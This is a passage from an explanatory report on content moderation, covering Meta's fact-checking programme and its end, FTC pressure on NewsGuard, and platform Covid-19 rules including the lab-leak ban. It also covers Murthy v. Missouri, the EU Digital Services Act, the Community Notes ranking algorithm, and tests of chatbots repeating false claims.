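Lead Stories replied that the "missing context" rating is for material that is true but could mislead, and that opponents of vaccination were sharing the article as proof that the whole trial was worthless. This concern was reasonable, because the sites enrolled about 1,000 of roughly 44,000 participants, and a reader who saw only the headline would not know that. But the concern was about what some readers would infer, so the BMJ could not fix it by correcting a fact. Lead Stories also said that it could not change the wording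 of Facebook's warnings, so the BMJ could not appeal to anyone who was responsible for both the rating and the message readers saw.

### Were the checkers politically biased?

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats.

Fact-checkers' ratings do fall unevenly between parties. Eric Ostermeier, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, examined PolitiFact's ratings over the 13 months to January 2011. PolitiFact had checked 191 statements by Republicans and 179 by Democrats, but gave its two worst ratings to 74 of the Republican statements and only 22 of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact's choice of statements caused the gap. A checker who rates every statement fairly can still produce a lopsided record by picking one party's worst claims and the other's ordinary ones.

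Defenders reply that one side may share more falsehoods. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Twitter in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. Among 9,000 politically active users from the 2020 election, Twitter had suspended users of a pro-Trump hashtag 4.4 times as often as users of a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true whether the sites were rated by professionals, by a group of ordinary people balanced by party, or by Republicans alone.

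So unequal penalties alone don't show bias. But the study rated whole websites, so it cannot rule out that Facebook's partners made slanted choices about individual posts. Those partners included the fact-checking arm of the Daily Caller, a conservative site, and some complaints came from the left. In 2018 The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, rated a story on the liberal site ThinkProgress false because of its headline about a Supreme Court nominee.

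### The end of the programme in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its US fact-checkers with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. He said the checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created (Stieber, 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, said they had checked too much legitimate political debate. Zuckerberg also cited the political environment after Donald Trump's election victory, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025). Trump said "Probably" when asked whether Meta was responding to his past threats against Zuckerberg.

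The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post and that Meta alone had decided the consequences of a rating. Both points are correct, although every partner knew that a "false" rating would sharply reduce a post's audience. Meta could have addressed its own complaint by keeping the labels but no longer demoting posts, or by adding an independent appeal. It did neither, and it published no audit to support its claim that the fact-checkers were biased.

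In April 2025 Meta stopped demoting fact-checked posts for US users and stopped counting them against US accounts (Meta, *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*). The news agency AFP kept checking American posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3% of the Instagram posts AFP's US bureau had checked since that month carried a corrective note. The unlabelled posts included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta responded that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the old US programme did.

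The programme continues in other countries, but Meta may end it there too. In September 2026 Meta began testing the replacement, Community Notes, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports that Meta is keeping its fact-checkers there during the test and not yet showing the notes to the public. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with the notes. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, made the same request and warned of real-world harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

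Governments can also push platforms toward fact-checking. In August 2026, Meta and TikTok agreed under EU pressure to fact-check claims about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, after a surge there left nearly 100 people dead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*).

### Pressure on other raters

Raters that don't depend on Meta have other customers, and a government can pressure those customers. NewsGuard, a New York company, scores more than 35,000 publishers for reliability and sells the scores to customers including advertisers who want to keep their ads off unreliable sites. Conservative outlets and officials accuse it of marking down right-wing publishers, which it denies.

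In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC demanded the company's records back to 2018, including its methods, ratings data and customers' names. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the commission in January 2026 to cancel the demand.

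Ferguson wrote the refusal, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He argued that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott publishers, and that 16 other demands in the same investigation were outstanding. Some had gone to organisations that did not rate news, which he took as evidence that the FTC was not retaliating against NewsGuard's opinions. An agreement among competing advertisers could break competition law, whatever ratings they relied on. But Ferguson was assessing a claim of retaliation for which much of NewsGuard's evidence was his own statements.

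The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025 it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, effectively barred Omnicom from using its ratings. The commission had revised the terms after public comments (FTC, 2025). Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which is openly hostile to the FTC, emphasises the role of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a poor rating.

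In April 2026 three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms. They may not direct a client's spending based on views about the "veracity of news reporting" unless the client explicitly asks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC then dropped its demand for records as no longer necessary.

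NewsGuard had sued in February, but a judge refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continued, finding that the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and by early October 2026 a panel of appeal judges had questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. In August 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a different judge had blocked as retaliation a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. The FTC has not had to show that any NewsGuard rating was wrong, yet the company has lost access to customers and spent heavily on lawyers.

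The US government has also used visa restrictions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had told its consulates to examine whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fields such as fact-checking or content moderation, and to refuse anyone they found complicit in censoring Americans. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the country, including Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a British rater of news sites that is also challenging an FTC demand in court. The government regards such work as pressure on American companies to suppress lawful speech. The policy gives fact-checkers abroad who hope to work in the United States a reason to change jobs.

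### Fact-checkers test chatbots

NewsGuard also tests chatbots regularly. It picks 10 false claims in the news and puts each to about 11 chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Its analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The latest edition, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), covers 11 chatbots, but NewsGuard gives the results only to readers who submit their contact details.

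Whether the chatbots NewsGuard tested got worse depends on whether a refusal is better than an error. NewsGuard (2025) announced that the rate of false claims had almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Over the same period, the share of answers that either repeated a falsehood or failed to respond fell from 49% to 35%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Ten claims are also a small sample. The combined failure rate dropped from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, probably more because of the choice of claims than because of any change in the models.

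Because every claim in the test is false, a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. Some critics also object that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke errors. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users include people with an agenda. That justifies including such prompts, but the average is then a poor measure of how often ordinary users receive false answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells testing and a database of false claims to AI companies and has used its audit figures to promote its own AI product.

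In a July 2026 test, six popular chatbots answered one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. NewsGuard supplied the stories and its fact checks, and the American broadcaster NPR graded the answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. For example, Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many "failed" answers had given useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

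Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the material. Publishing a correction is therefore not enough to fix a model's answers, but it seems to help. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more mistakes where reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on the same claims. Meta has paid for many such articles, so if it ends the programme worldwide, AI companies may have fewer fact-checking articles to train on.

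## Platform rules: Covid-19 claims and European appeal rights

Facebook's fact-checkers rated individual posts and never deleted them. From January 2020, the company also kept its own list of false Covid-19 claims and deleted posts that made them, anywhere in the world. It relied on health agencies to decide which claims were false. Twitter and YouTube adopted similar rules within months. All three companies have since dropped or cut back these rules, and Facebook had to withdraw one of its best-known rulings, which treated the claim that the virus was man-made as false. The European Union now regulates how platforms apply such rules but still lets them write their own.

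### How a claim got onto the list

Before the pandemic, Facebook removed false health claims only in local emergencies. During a measles outbreak in Samoa in 2019, for example, it deleted nine vaccine hoaxes after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF. On 28 January 2020 it adopted a worldwide policy, which Meta (2022) described when asking its Oversight Board for advice. During a public health emergency, the company would remove a claim if leading health organisations or local health authorities called it false and thought it could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. Meta wrote that it "would not make its own truth or falsity assessments".

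But Meta chose which claims to ask health agencies about. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, published in April 2023, draws on samples of the correspondence, which show that Meta looked for claims on its platforms and sent them to the agencies. In one exchange, Meta asked whether it was false that Covid-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The agency answered that there was no evidence of heart attacks and that unfounded fear of them could put people off. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in male adolescents and young adults. Meta's moderators and software therefore had to distinguish a false claim about heart problems from a very similar true one.

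By 2022 Meta's list had about 80 claims. They concerned the existence and severity of the disease, how it spreads, guaranteed cures, precautions such as masks and vaccines, and access to hospitals. They ranged from narrow claims, such as that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment, to much broader ones, such as that distancing does not help prevent the spread of the virus. Meta made exceptions for political opinions, jokes, personal experiences and questions, so a user could ask "Do vaccines cause autism?" but not assert that they do.

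Each deletion counted as a strike against the account. After enough strikes, Meta stopped recommending the account and blocked it from earning money, and it removed some pages and groups. Between March 2020 and July 2022, the company deleted 27 million posts and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. That share, just under 5%, does not measure Meta's error rate, because some users never appealed and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

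Twitter began applying its Covid-19 rules in March 2020 and YouTube in May, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Both also judged falsehood by official advice. Twitter acted on posts that went against guidance from authoritative health sources, and YouTube barred videos that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. Both could close the accounts of repeat offenders. YouTube had removed roughly 200,000 videos by October 2020, as a company executive confirmed in testimony quoted by Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee.

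Relying on the agencies' authority gave the companies a defence against the charge that they were deciding for themselves what was true. It also made their rules depend on what the agencies believed at the time, including on questions that scientists had barely begun to study.

### The laboratory-origin claim

People who suspected a laboratory in Wuhan, China, thought either that scientists had engineered the virus or that a natural virus had escaped. Facebook's published list named only the first claim, as "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured". But an internal email to Mark Zuckerberg described the rule as removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory", which suggests that staff did not distinguish between the two claims.

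At first Facebook only reduced the reach of what it called conspiracy theories about the virus's origin. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, it added the claim that the virus was man-made to the list of claims it would remove. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that Facebook kept updating, listed this claim with others, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and described them all as debunked. On 9 February, a WHO-led team visiting Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely".

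Official certainty soon weakened. When the team's report came out on 30 March, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said all hypotheses remained open and the laboratory theory needed further investigation. On 14 May, 18 scientists argued in Science that an accidental release and a natural origin were both still viable. On 26 May, President Joe Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the question. Facebook announced the same day that it would stop removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts (Fortune, 2021).

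The claim had been on Facebook's list for 107 days, during which nobody had proved it. By 2023 the FBI and the US Energy Department had judged a laboratory leak the more likely explanation, while other US intelligence agencies disagreed. Facebook's error was therefore to treat an open question as settled. Its policy covered false claims and had no separate rule for claims that nobody could yet confirm or disprove.

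The claim also fit poorly with the policy's requirement of imminent harm. Meta said health experts had advised it to focus on false cures, bad advice about prevention or treatment, and false information about health services or the location and severity of outbreaks. Someone who thinks a laboratory made the virus has as much reason to avoid catching it as anyone else. Stories about the origin may have encouraged hostility towards Asian people, and a US civil rights group told the Oversight Board about the scapegoating of Asian Americans, but this harm is different from the one in the policy.

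When Facebook reversed its policy, it said it would "no longer remove" the claim, but did not promise to restore deleted posts or cancel the strikes users had received for them. Since December 2020, it had been notifying users who had liked or commented on a removed Covid-19 post and telling them why the post was false. It could have used the same notifications to tell users that a verdict had changed, but it announced no plan to do so. Outsiders could not easily assess the damage because the page listing the banned claims had no record of changes and Meta's quarterly enforcement reports left out misinformation.

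Another rule on the list held up well. From 30 January 2020 Facebook removed claims that drinking bleach cures the coronavirus. Rejecting this claim required no new research on the virus, because bleach is poisonous whatever disease a person has, and the claim directly endangers anyone who acts on it. The problem was also real, since people the Oversight Board consulted in several regions mentioned the promotion of bleach. Yet Facebook applied the same penalty to the claim in the origin dispute, where the Chinese government controlled much of the evidence and the investigation had hardly started.

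Removing a claim can be a mistake even when the claim is false. Facebook deleted a French post claiming that hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malarial drug, cured Covid-19 when taken with an antibiotic. In January 2021 the Oversight Board overturned the decision without endorsing the cure. People in France could not get the drugs without a prescription, so the Board doubted that the post would cause imminent harm. Facebook restored the post but kept the rule, arguing that people who believe in a cure are less likely to take precautions. That is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "imminent".

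### The Oversight Board's advice and the end of the rules

In July 2022 Meta asked the Board whether it should keep removing Covid-19 claims or switch to labels, fact-checks or reduced reach. The Board's members disagreed and described their answer as a compromise. They advised Meta to keep removing the claims while the WHO's emergency declaration lasted, partly because Meta insisted on one global policy, and loosening the rules everywhere could have done the most harm in countries with low vaccination rates and weak health services.

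The Board also wanted Meta to regularly re-examine each of the 80 claims, hear dissenting scientists, explain its reasons and publish a log of changes. It asked for figures on government requests to remove posts, and for a way to appeal a fact-checker's label to a different fact-checker. Meta had already changed its position on at least two claims, about the virus's origin and its death rate, but had not asked the health agencies again whether the remaining claims were still false.

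The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the Board published its advice. In *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, updated that June, Meta declined to review the claims one by one because its policy applied only during an emergency. But it agreed to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence available when it last evaluated the policy. Meta would keep removing the claims only in countries that still considered Covid-19 an emergency, which no longer included the United States, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*.

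Meta understandably did not want to audit rules it was mostly abandoning. But an audit would have shown how many of the 80 verdicts still held after three years of research, which would help anyone writing such a list for the next epidemic.

Twitter stopped enforcing its Covid-19 rules in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. YouTube retired its last separate Covid-19 rules by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). In September 2025, CBS News reported, lawyers for YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, responded to subpoenas with a letter to the House Judiciary Committee. They promised that creators could return if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking Covid-19 or election rules that no longer applied.

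Some of those creators had been off the platform for years. The offer covered people who had spread plain falsehoods as well as anyone YouTube had wrongly punished, so it was more an amnesty than a correction. YouTube did not say which of its past decisions it now considered mistaken.

### Did officials push the platforms?

The companies named health agencies as their authorities, but critics argue that the White House also shaped the rules. The fullest collection of evidence is *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican-led staff. It is partisan, but it quotes the companies' own emails.

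The evidence of pressure is strongest for vaccines. In March 2021 Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser, told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, complained that Facebook had left up a video questioning a vaccine, and added that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". White House spokespeople also publicly raised the possibility of changing competition law and platforms' legal protection from liability for users' posts. That August an internal Facebook email attributed work on tougher measures to "continued criticism of our approach" from the administration. In September YouTube sent the White House a proposed vaccine policy and asked for feedback before finalising it.

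The evidence about the laboratory claim is harder to interpret. In July 2021 Facebook's Nick Clegg asked why the company had removed the claim. An employee replied, "Because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more", and added, "We shouldn't have done it." A month earlier, Zuckerberg had written that the company would often regret compromising its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction".

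However, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Facebook announced its wider rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, cited an internal email that blamed "tense conversations with the new Administration". The committee's report itself says Facebook acted "preemptively" on the virus's origin, and concludes that the White House turned out to care mainly about vaccines. This suggests Facebook was guessing what a new government wanted. If so, officials influenced the rule without asking for it, and a ban on threats would not have prevented that.

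Facebook's later statements also need some caution, because by July 2021 the company had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. On 16 July Biden accused it of "killing people". The same day, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, Zuckerberg asked colleagues whether they could say publicly that the White House had pressed them to censor the laboratory theory.

### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

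In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials, arguing that the officials' pressure on platforms violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A district court ordered several agencies to stop pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had probably coerced the companies.

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three because the challengers lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to a particular official's actions. The majority found that the platforms had started restricting the challengers' posts before the disputed contacts, had sometimes refused officials' requests and had their own reasons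 to moderate. The contacts had also become much less frequent by 2022.

The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The majority expressly took no view on the appeals court's test for when government pressure makes a private company's decision count as the government's own. The Court had confirmed a few weeks earlier, in another case, that officials may not coerce a company into suppressing speech. But it remained unclear when repeated complaints, combined with hints about new laws, amount to coercion. Alito would have ruled the officials' conduct unconstitutional, and he warned that future officials would learn to apply pressure with more sophistication.

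The ruling also showed how hard it is for a user to challenge such pressure. The platform decides what to delete and the official's messages are usually private, so a user whose post is deleted may never find out that an official was involved. Even with thousands of emails in evidence, the challengers could rarely connect a message to a particular deletion.

The dispute ended in March 2026 with a settlement. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, it bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. Officials may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The order lasts ten years and covers only the accounts of the people and states that sued, according to Particle's *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure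 on Social Media*. The Trump administration settled on behalf of the agencies, but the disputed conduct took place under the Biden administration, so neither side had much reason to defend it.

Government pressure can also affect what companies later say about it. In a September 2025 letter, Alphabet said it was "unacceptable and wrong" for any government, including Biden's, to try to dictate moderation, according to The Daily Signal. Raskin replied that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees and that none had described coercion, though in several of the quoted answers the witness said only that they could not recall any. Raskin also noted that, within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a suspended account. Both accounts are partisan, and Alphabet's statements about either administration are weak evidence because the company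 needs the goodwill of whoever is in power.

### The European alternative

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, does not define misinformation or list false claims. Platforms can ban lawful posts under their own rules, but they must follow a set procedure.

If Facebook deletes a post by someone in Spain, it must tell the author which rule the post broke, what facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. It must do the same if it reduces the post's reach, stops it earning money or suspends the account. The author then has at least six months to complain to Facebook free of charge, and Facebook cannot leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. Someone who reported a post as illegal can complain in the same way if Facebook leaves it up.

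The author can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The platform must cooperate in good faith and pay the body's fees if it loses. It does not have to follow the decision, but the author can still sue. The BMJ had no such body to turn to over its "missing context" label.

Large platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and the outcomes of outside disputes. Meta's Covid-19 figures gave deletions and restorations but not the number of appeals, so nobody could calculate how often appeals succeeded. A reversal rate would still depend partly on who chose to complain, as with Singapore's appeals.

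These rights are better at correcting a misapplied rule than a mistaken one. If the Act had been in force in March 2021, the author of a deleted post claiming the virus was man-made would have received an explanation and a review of the decision. But the post broke Facebook's rule as written. A reviewer could have asked whether the rule respected freedom of expression, which the Act requires platforms to take into account, but would probably have hesitated to overrule the WHO on virology. The error was in the list, and only a review of the list, such as the one the Oversight Board recommended, was likely to find it.

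The procedure also depends on an author who knows their post was removed and wants it restored. When a chatbot omits a claim or wrongly calls it false, there may be no such person, because usually only the user sees the answer.

### Risk assessments and official views

The Act places further duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to public health, elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In a serious public health or security crisis, it can also require a platform to take special measures, although the platform chooses which ones.

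A separate disinformation code adds more specific promises, such as cutting off advertising money and working with fact-checkers. Companies sign it voluntarily, and Twitter left in 2023. Since July 2025 it has been a formal code of conduct under the Act, so auditors check whether signatories keep their promises, and the Commission can consider the code when judging how a platform handles its risks.

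Critics argue that these duties push platforms towards official views even though the Act lists no forbidden claims. *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), from the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, alleges that the Commission used more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 to press platforms into changing their global rules. Some of those years predate the Act, so it cannot explain all of the alleged pressure, and one would expect regulators to meet the companies they supervise.

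The underlying objection applies even without secret meetings, because the Commission judges whether a platform has done enough about risks to public health and can impose a very large fine. A cautious company may decide it is safest to remove whatever health officials call false, as Facebook did in 2021 without any such law.

However, the Act also requires platforms to assess the risk to freedom of expression, so deleting too much lawful speech could count against them. Wrongful deletions are harder to notice than false rumours, because journalists and officials can see a rumour spreading but not a post that has been removed. The complaint figures reveal some of these deletions, but they will help only if the Commission is as willing to act on a high rate of wrongful removals as on a viral falsehood.

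## Community Notes: corrections chosen by users and an algorithm

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), relies on ordinary users rather than ministers, health agencies or professional fact-checkers to say what is false. Users write short corrections called notes and rate each other's, and an algorithm selects the notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful. X displays those notes under the posts and leaves the posts up. Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Meta has since adopted the method. In June 2026, AI wrote more than half of the notes that X displayed.

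### How a note reaches the public

To take part, a user needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Contributors can propose a note on any post they find misleading. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

Twitter's first algorithm recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, but a large or well-organised camp could reach that share by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement they built at Twitter, which predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

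predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The overall average reflects how readily contributors rate notes helpful, and leniency is how far one rater departs from that average. The rater's and the note's positions are numbers on a single scale. Their product is added to the predicted rating, which therefore goes up when both positions are on the same side of zero and down when they are on opposite sides. The note's general helpfulness is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms.

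The algorithm works out the positions from past ratings alone, without asking anyone about politics. In practice, the scale closely matches the political divide between left and right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

X displays a note if its general helpfulness is at least 0.40. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold as the 2022 paper, although X has added further checks since then.

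Agreement within one camp rarely raises a note's general helpfulness to 0.40. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the real ratings, subject to a penalty on large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty was 0.15 times the square of a note's general helpfulness and only 0.03 times the square of its position. If a note's position can explain its approval, the algorithm therefore attributes most of the approval to position.

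Suppose the overall average is 0.5, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and the two camps have positions of +1 and −1. Two notes each receive ten ratings, all of them helpful. Note A's ratings all come from the +1 camp, while note B gets five from each camp. With the 2022 penalties, the results are:

| | Note A (one camp) | Note B (both camps) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of helpful ratings | 100% | 100% |
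| Note's position | 0.42 | 0 |
| Note's general helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Predicted rating from the −1 camp | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

Position cannot explain note B's approval, because any value that raised the prediction for one camp would lower it for the other. Note A could still qualify. If ten people from the −1 camp also rated it helpful, its general helpfulness would rise to 0.50. (The real calculation also estimates every rater's leniency and position at the same time, from all the ratings on the platform.)

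### Accuracy and effect on sharing

The evidence that displayed notes are accurate is encouraging but narrow. A 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, cite the study in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Notes about vaccines can link to plenty of official data, so the figure may not hold for notes about a war or a political scandal.

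In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users to test whether notes change minds. Some saw potentially misleading tweets alone, and others saw the same tweets with a note. People who saw notes that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a later experiment on Twitter, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The survey measured how much notes reduced agreement with the tweet, so a persuasive but false note would also have looked effective.

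Studies from outside the company also found that posts were shared less after receiving notes. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that posts got 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have without one. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues put the average reduction at 62% and found that the odds of users deleting their posts roughly doubled.

These effects depend heavily on timing. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while notes attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

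### Most notes never appear

Many notes arrive too late to have the larger effect. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites two estimates of the average delay between a post and its note, 65.7 hours and 26 hours. X adds some of the delay on purpose. According to X's documentation, since at least March 2025 every qualifying note has waited 30 minutes or more, and up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that it will soon lose its "helpful" status.

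Between January 2021 and January 2025, X displayed 8.3% of proposed notes, and 87.7% remained in the category "needs more ratings". Many of those may have been poor or unnecessary. But another study the Board cites examined misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and found that X never showed the note on 74% of them.

The gaps matter most during elections and crises. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached "helpful" status, according to Poynter (2024), and only about 13% of all notes concerned the election. Some of the top-rated notes addressed whether French has a word for "toes". VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the think tank Demos that, during the riots in Britain that summer, notes were largely invisible to users and failed to limit the false claims fuelling the violence.

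Polarised topics are hard for this method by design, because a note needs approval from people with opposing loyalties. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that a rule change in September 2022 made this worse. Twitter began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's final status. New contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes, and writers lost that right if three of their last five notes ended up "not helpful".

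The researchers compared the public data from before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their position and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received fewer notes than other topics. The researchers conclude that people in the minority began voting with the expected winner to protect their standing.

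The weaker correlation could also mean that contributors had become less partisan, which is what Twitter wanted. Elon Musk bought the company in the same month, and the study has no similar platform for comparison, so the rule may not explain the whole change. Still, the incentive exists, and it is bad for a system that relies on independent opinions. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if they regularly disagree with the majority. In their tests on past data, this approach predicted ratings better than X's method.

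### Who can manipulate the result

A hostile minority can block a true note, although publishing a false one requires approval from both camps. In the example above, note B would drop just below the threshold if one of its ten raters switched to "not helpful", and its score would fall to zero if all five raters in one camp switched. With 100 ratings, about ten would have to switch to push the note below the threshold.

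Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a likely case of coordinated rating. An account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim earned "helpful" status within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later it lost that status. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, but Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and one other.

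X has several defences. The phone requirement makes fake accounts more expensive, and the model that delays unstable notes checks for sudden bursts of ratings. According to *contributor scores*, a page of the Community Notes documentation, the system also gives more weight to people who are good at predicting what both sides will find helpful. That should weaken a crude campaign, but it is also the kind of reward that Alimohammadi and colleagues blame for conformity. A patient group could build a good record on uncontroversial notes before using its influence on the ones it cares about.

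X has far more power over the system than any Telegram channel, because it decides who can contribute, which formula to use and where the threshold lies, and it can change all of these without anyone's consent. The main safeguard is that X publishes both the code and the data. Anyone who suspects the company of burying a note about its owner can download the ratings, rerun the calculation and compare the result. Alimohammadi and colleagues rebuilt weekly scores this way. The documentation also includes a dated list of changes, which Facebook's list of false Covid-19 claims lacked.

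However, contributors appear in the data only under pseudonyms, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether one person runs many accounts. Publication helps people notice an unfair change but does not let them reverse it, and X could stop publishing.

### Meta's version and the advice on other countries

Meta built its system on X's open-source code when it ended its US fact-checking programme. Contributors must be adults with accounts more than six months old, and every note must link to a source. A note does not affect the post's reach or the account that posted it. Contributors can add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers could not check. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that contributors used this freedom during the 2026 midterm elections, although some of the notes were not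 really fact checks.

When a post receives a note, Meta also notifies people who have already shared or commented on it. This partly makes up for late notes, because the correction can reach people who would never have returned to the post.

Meta's *Community Notes* says that the company "does not decide what gets rated or written". But Meta chose the formula, admits the contributors, and removes notes that break its content rules. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* confirms that the company also still deletes some dangerous misinformation itself.

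By September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States and had published more than 50,000 notes. Over 200 million people there saw one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and worries that people will stop writing notes if nobody sees them. These figures don't measure how many false posts went without a note.

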